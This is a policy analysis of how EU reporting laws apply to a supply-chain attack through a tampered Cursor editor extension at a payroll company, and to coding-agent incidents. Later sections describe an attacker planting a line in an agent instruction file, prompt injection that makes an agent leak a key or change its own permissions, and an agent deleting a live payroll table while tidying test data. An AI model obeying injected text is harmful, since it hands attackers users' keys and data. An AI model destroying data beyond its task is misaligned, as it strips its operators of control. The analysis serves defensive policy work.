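| Fri 30 Oct, 08:30 | The security officer reads Cursor's notice and starts a search | None yet |
| 09:15 | She finds version 2.1.313 and the planted key on two laptops, which have sent out staff names and email addresses | Data protection authority, Mon 09:15, if there is a risk to staff |
| 13:00 | Login records on the Mac reveal the attacker's visit and the exposed keys | Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2: first reports Sat 13:00, second reports Mon 13:00 |
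| 14:00 | She telephones the bank | The bank's 24-hour limit under DORA: Sat 14:00 |
| 16:00 | Server logs show that the attacker downloaded bank employees' salary records, and she tells the bank at once | The bank's data protection report: Mon 16:00 |
| 18:00 | The bank finds that the attacker also used a stored connection to enter its own network, and classifies the incident as major | The bank's first DORA report: Fri 22:00 |
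| 19:30 | Cursor adds version 2.1.312 to its notice, and the officer finds the third laptop | No new deadline, but the next reports must include it |
| Mon 2 Nov, 22:00 | The bank's second DORA report is due, if it sent the first at the last minute | Final report: 2 December |

The company's final reports under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act would also be due on 2 December if it sent the second reports on the last day allowed.

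The security officer has nothing to report at 08:30, because a warning about other people's computers doesn't mean hers was attacked. But she can't postpone the reporting deadlines by delaying her search. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. It also expects a prompt investigation after the first warning, so an officer who read the notice on Friday and started looking on Tuesday would have trouble justifying the delay.

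The officer missed the third laptop because she searched by version number, and Cursor's first notice named only 2.1.313. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the updated notice, dates the addition of 2.1.312 to 11:30 am Pacific time on 30 October. The update also lists different file fingerprints for 2.1.313 and assigns one of the original two to 2.1.312. A company that checked files only against the first list could therefore have cleared an infected machine. Searching all 120 developers' computers for the attacker's key would have found all three laptops at 09:15.

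The first two reports fall due on a Saturday, which in 2026 was also a public holiday in nine of the 16 German states. Deadlines in hours keep running through weekends and holidays. A first report can be short, covering the suspected cause and any effect in other countries, so the company should send what it knows and correct it later. By then the attacker may already have used stolen credentials. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* notes that criminals did so within hours in the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. The company therefore needs to revoke the pipeline key and the hosting key at 13:00 on Friday, before starting on the forms.

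DORA requires a bank's contracts to oblige technology suppliers to help after an incident, but the bank's reporting deadline starts only when the bank learns of the incident. If the payroll company had called on Monday, the bank would have reported on Monday without missing any deadline, even though an attacker had been in its network all weekend. The bank's contract should therefore require the supplier to notify it within a set number of hours. If the attacker had reached only the hosted staff payroll, the bank might have had nothing to report, because DORA requires reports only of major incidents, and an incident is major only if it affects critical services.

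The payroll company has to check its contract for any duty to notify the US agency. The standard clause in defence contracts requires reporting within 72 hours of discovery when an incident affects protected defence information, but it would not cover ordinary payroll software at a civilian agency. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to inform affected users but does not specify whether that includes users outside the EU. The company should tell the agency at the same time as the hospital, because the same pipeline produces both copies.

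In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies send reports under several laws through one entry point and extending the data protection deadline from 72 to 96 hours. A single form would have saved the security officer some time that Friday, but she would still have had to do the hard part, which was deciding which events counted as severe, significant or risky to people. Until the proposal becomes law, she should work to the 72-hour deadline.

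### Which duties fall on the publisher, the marketplace, the company and the bank

Anthropic, the extension's publisher, probably had nothing to report. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in its genuine extension or touch its systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, read literally, might still require it to report, because malicious code ran on the computers of people who use its product. But a recital describes severe incidents as ones that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, and the attacker changed copies of the extension that Cursor stored. Anthropic could report voluntarily under Article 15.

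Cursor's duty is much clearer. A marketplace that only hosts software falls outside the Act, but Cursor also makes the editor, and the editor can't install extensions without the marketplace. The marketplace is therefore probably part of the product, which would mean malicious code reached users through the product itself. Cursor knew by 21:35 German time on Thursday at the latest, so its first report was due by the same time on Friday. These reports aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether Cursor sent one. It may also have to report under data protection law because of the old session records and support emails, and possibly under NIS2 if its cloud agents make it a cloud provider in the EU.

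The payroll company has the most reports to write because it is a manufacturer, a cloud provider and an employer. It handles the salary records of the bank's staff on the bank's behalf, so it must tell the bank without undue delay. The bank then reports to the authority and, if the risk is high, tells the employees. The bank's DORA report replaces the one it would otherwise make under NIS2.

If the payroll company sold only installed software, NIS2 would probably not cover it. On Friday morning, it would then have to file at most a data protection report about two employees' names and email addresses. The attacker's ability to log in to a developer's computer is much more dangerous, but the company would have to report it only once it saw a threat to its product.

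### Following the compromise to the customer

A patient attacker with a developer's access could hold off on stealing records and first add one line to the project's instruction file, telling every agent that works there to use a certain logging package. Colleagues' agents would read the line the next morning, even on laptops that never had the malicious extension. One of them would add the package, the build pipeline would include it, and the hospital would receive it in the next payroll update. Cleaning three laptops would leave the line in the instruction file.

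| Link | Binding duty in late 2026 | Added from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Cursor reports, as maker of the editor; a pure host has no duty | Commercial distributors must pass on flaws they learn of |
| Developer's machine | The company, under NIS2 and data protection law | Its product risk assessment must cover development |
| Instruction file | Nobody has a specific duty | The agent's vendor must protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes |
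| Package | A commercial publisher reports; a volunteer does not | The company must take care over components it includes |
| Build pipeline | The company reports if malicious code could enter its product | Its documentation must describe production |
| Release | The company reports and informs affected users | It must correct, withdraw or recall the product |
| Customer's update | The bank tests changes under DORA; the hospital manages suppliers under NIS2; a small shop has no duty | Nothing new |

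The duties are strongest at the release and weakest at the instruction file and the package, where an attacker's change is easiest to miss. The attacker edited the file with a valid account, so the agents that followed it worked as their vendors intended. A reviewer may mistake the attacker's line for a colleague's preference. Once the company discovers what the package does, it has to report, because the malicious code is now in its product. Before then, only the general security duties in NIS2, if they apply, oblige anyone to look for the line.

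Information also moves mainly from companies to authorities and from suppliers to customers. If the payroll company had noticed the strange key first, no law would have required it to tell Cursor or Anthropic. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, but an editor extension is not a component of payroll software. The company should still alert the marketplace, because up to 5,000 other users could depend on the warning.

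### Tools that never reach the customer

The gap for development tools is smaller than it first looks. The malicious extension copied one commercial product and came through another, so at least one manufacturer had to report. The payroll company must also report if the tool's compromise threatens the company's own releases.

The gap is wider for tools that a company builds for itself. If the payroll company wrote its own coding agent, or an MCP server that connects agents to its salary database, nobody would legally be the tool's manufacturer. No outsider would have a duty to fix it, and the hospital's bill of materials would not list it. The company's own duties would start only when the tool endangered the product or personal data.

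One remedy is to require software producers to keep a dated record of every tool that can change their code or releases, and to tell a customer on request whether a release passed through a tool later found to be compromised. The record could be part of the technical documentation that manufacturers must keep from December 2027, so guidance or a technical standard might be enough, without a new law.

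The main objection is that such a record would help attackers choose targets. A hospital would also struggle to use a list of several hundred programs that change weekly. Both are reasons not to publish the list, but they are much weaker objections to keeping it privately and answering a specific question after an incident, such as "did anyone who worked on release 4.2 use Cursor on 29 October?" Keeping the record would still be a burden, and a heavier one for a company of five people than for one with 120 developers.

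### Volunteer projects and marketplaces

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover volunteers or marketplaces that only host software, so a volunteer's editor extension could turn malicious without anyone who wrote or distributed it having to report it or warn its users.

Lawmakers could place a duty on the marketplace instead of the volunteer. The marketplace might have to hold new releases for a few hours, check that they come from the expected publisher, and warn everyone who installed a bad one. Registries already do some of this by choice. For example, PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM packages in well under a day.

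Many registries are non-profit services with small staffs, and heavy duties could lead them to drop small projects or charge for listing them. A duty to warn users would be awkward too. Cursor could say it would contact affected users directly because it knew who had requested which copy, but PyPI lets people download packages without an account, so it would have to start collecting personal data to do the same. Holding releases also delays urgent security fixes.

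A hold would not have helped against the October attack, because the attacker wrote directly to the storage from which the marketplace served extensions. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped either. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that such a check "doesn't help when the publisher is real". If Anthropic had signed the extension and the editor had verified the signature, the check would have exposed the altered copy, unless the attacker could also change the editor's check.

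A duty would therefore be better placed on the makers of commercial editors and agents that install extensions automatically. They earn money from the product, already have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, and can refuse unsigned or altered files from any source. Volunteers could go on publishing as before, but they would have to sign their releases for those editors to accept them. Some would find that a burden, and a few large companies would gain more influence over which extensions people can use.

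### An agent that text misleads

Suppose the payroll agent reads a hidden instruction in a bug report and sends a key to an outsider, with no error anywhere in its code. The deployer's reporting duties apply as usual, because none of them requires a flaw in the software. Under NIS2 and DORA, they depend on the effect of the incident, and under data protection law, on whether someone gained access to personal data.

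Prompt injection probably counts as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case a vendor would have to report it within 24 hours of getting reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, but prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so the vendor could delay that report indefinitely. Vendors will probably argue that the product worked as designed, and in many cases they will never hear about the attack because it happened on a customer's laptop.

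The Commission could settle this by issuing guidance that asks vendors to report any injection that gets past a limit they have promised to enforce, such as a folder boundary or a required approval. Vendors would then report hidden text that makes an agent change its own permissions, as happened with Kilo Code, but not hidden text that makes it write a rude comment in the code.

This test would reward vendors that promise little. An agent with no sandbox has no boundary to break, so its maker would report less often than a careful competitor. The Commission would need to pair the test with minimum limits, which it could take from the secure default settings that the Act requires from December 2027. Vendors may also object that a detailed report on an attack that still works is dangerous if it leaks. The Act already reduces that risk, but does not remove it, by letting national response teams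 delay passing on sensitive reports.

### An agent that oversteps on its own

If an agent asked to tidy old test data deletes a live payroll table, the deployer may have to report it even though there was no attack. Data protection law counts accidental loss of personal data as a breach. NIS2 and DORA also cover accidents, so the deployer could have to report the loss under those rules if payday is two days away and the backups are bad.

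The vendor usually has no matching duty. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but here no attacker exploited a vulnerability, and the act's recital on severe incidents concerns the manufacturer's own processes. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but a coding agent is rarely high-risk. Makers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice gives them between two and 15 days depending on the harm. For these models, a serious incident means harm such as death, major damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so most deleted database tables would not qualify.

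As a result, ten companies could each lose data because of the same behaviour in the same agent, report it to different authorities as separate accidents, and never learn of the other cases. The vendor might hear of only two of them, through its support desk.

Aviation investigators handle a similar problem by comparing confidential reports of near misses to find common causes. A scheme for agents could collect reports of agents changing or deleting things outside their task, along with the model, harness version and permissions involved. ENISA could run it, since it already receives reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

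Deciding what lies outside a task is difficult. Anthropic found that many of its automatic check's misses came from misjudging consent, such as what a request to "clean up" allowed. Companies that gave vague instructions might blame the agent, and vendors would dispute the reports. Firms that keep poor logs would also file few reports, and they probably have the most trouble.

Reports would be more reliable if they covered only cases where the agent caused a loss that the company could not reverse and a log shows both the request and the action. This narrow threshold would miss most overstepping, including near misses, but the reports would be specific enough for a vendor to reproduce the incident. A voluntary scheme could begin with such reports before any legal duty exists.
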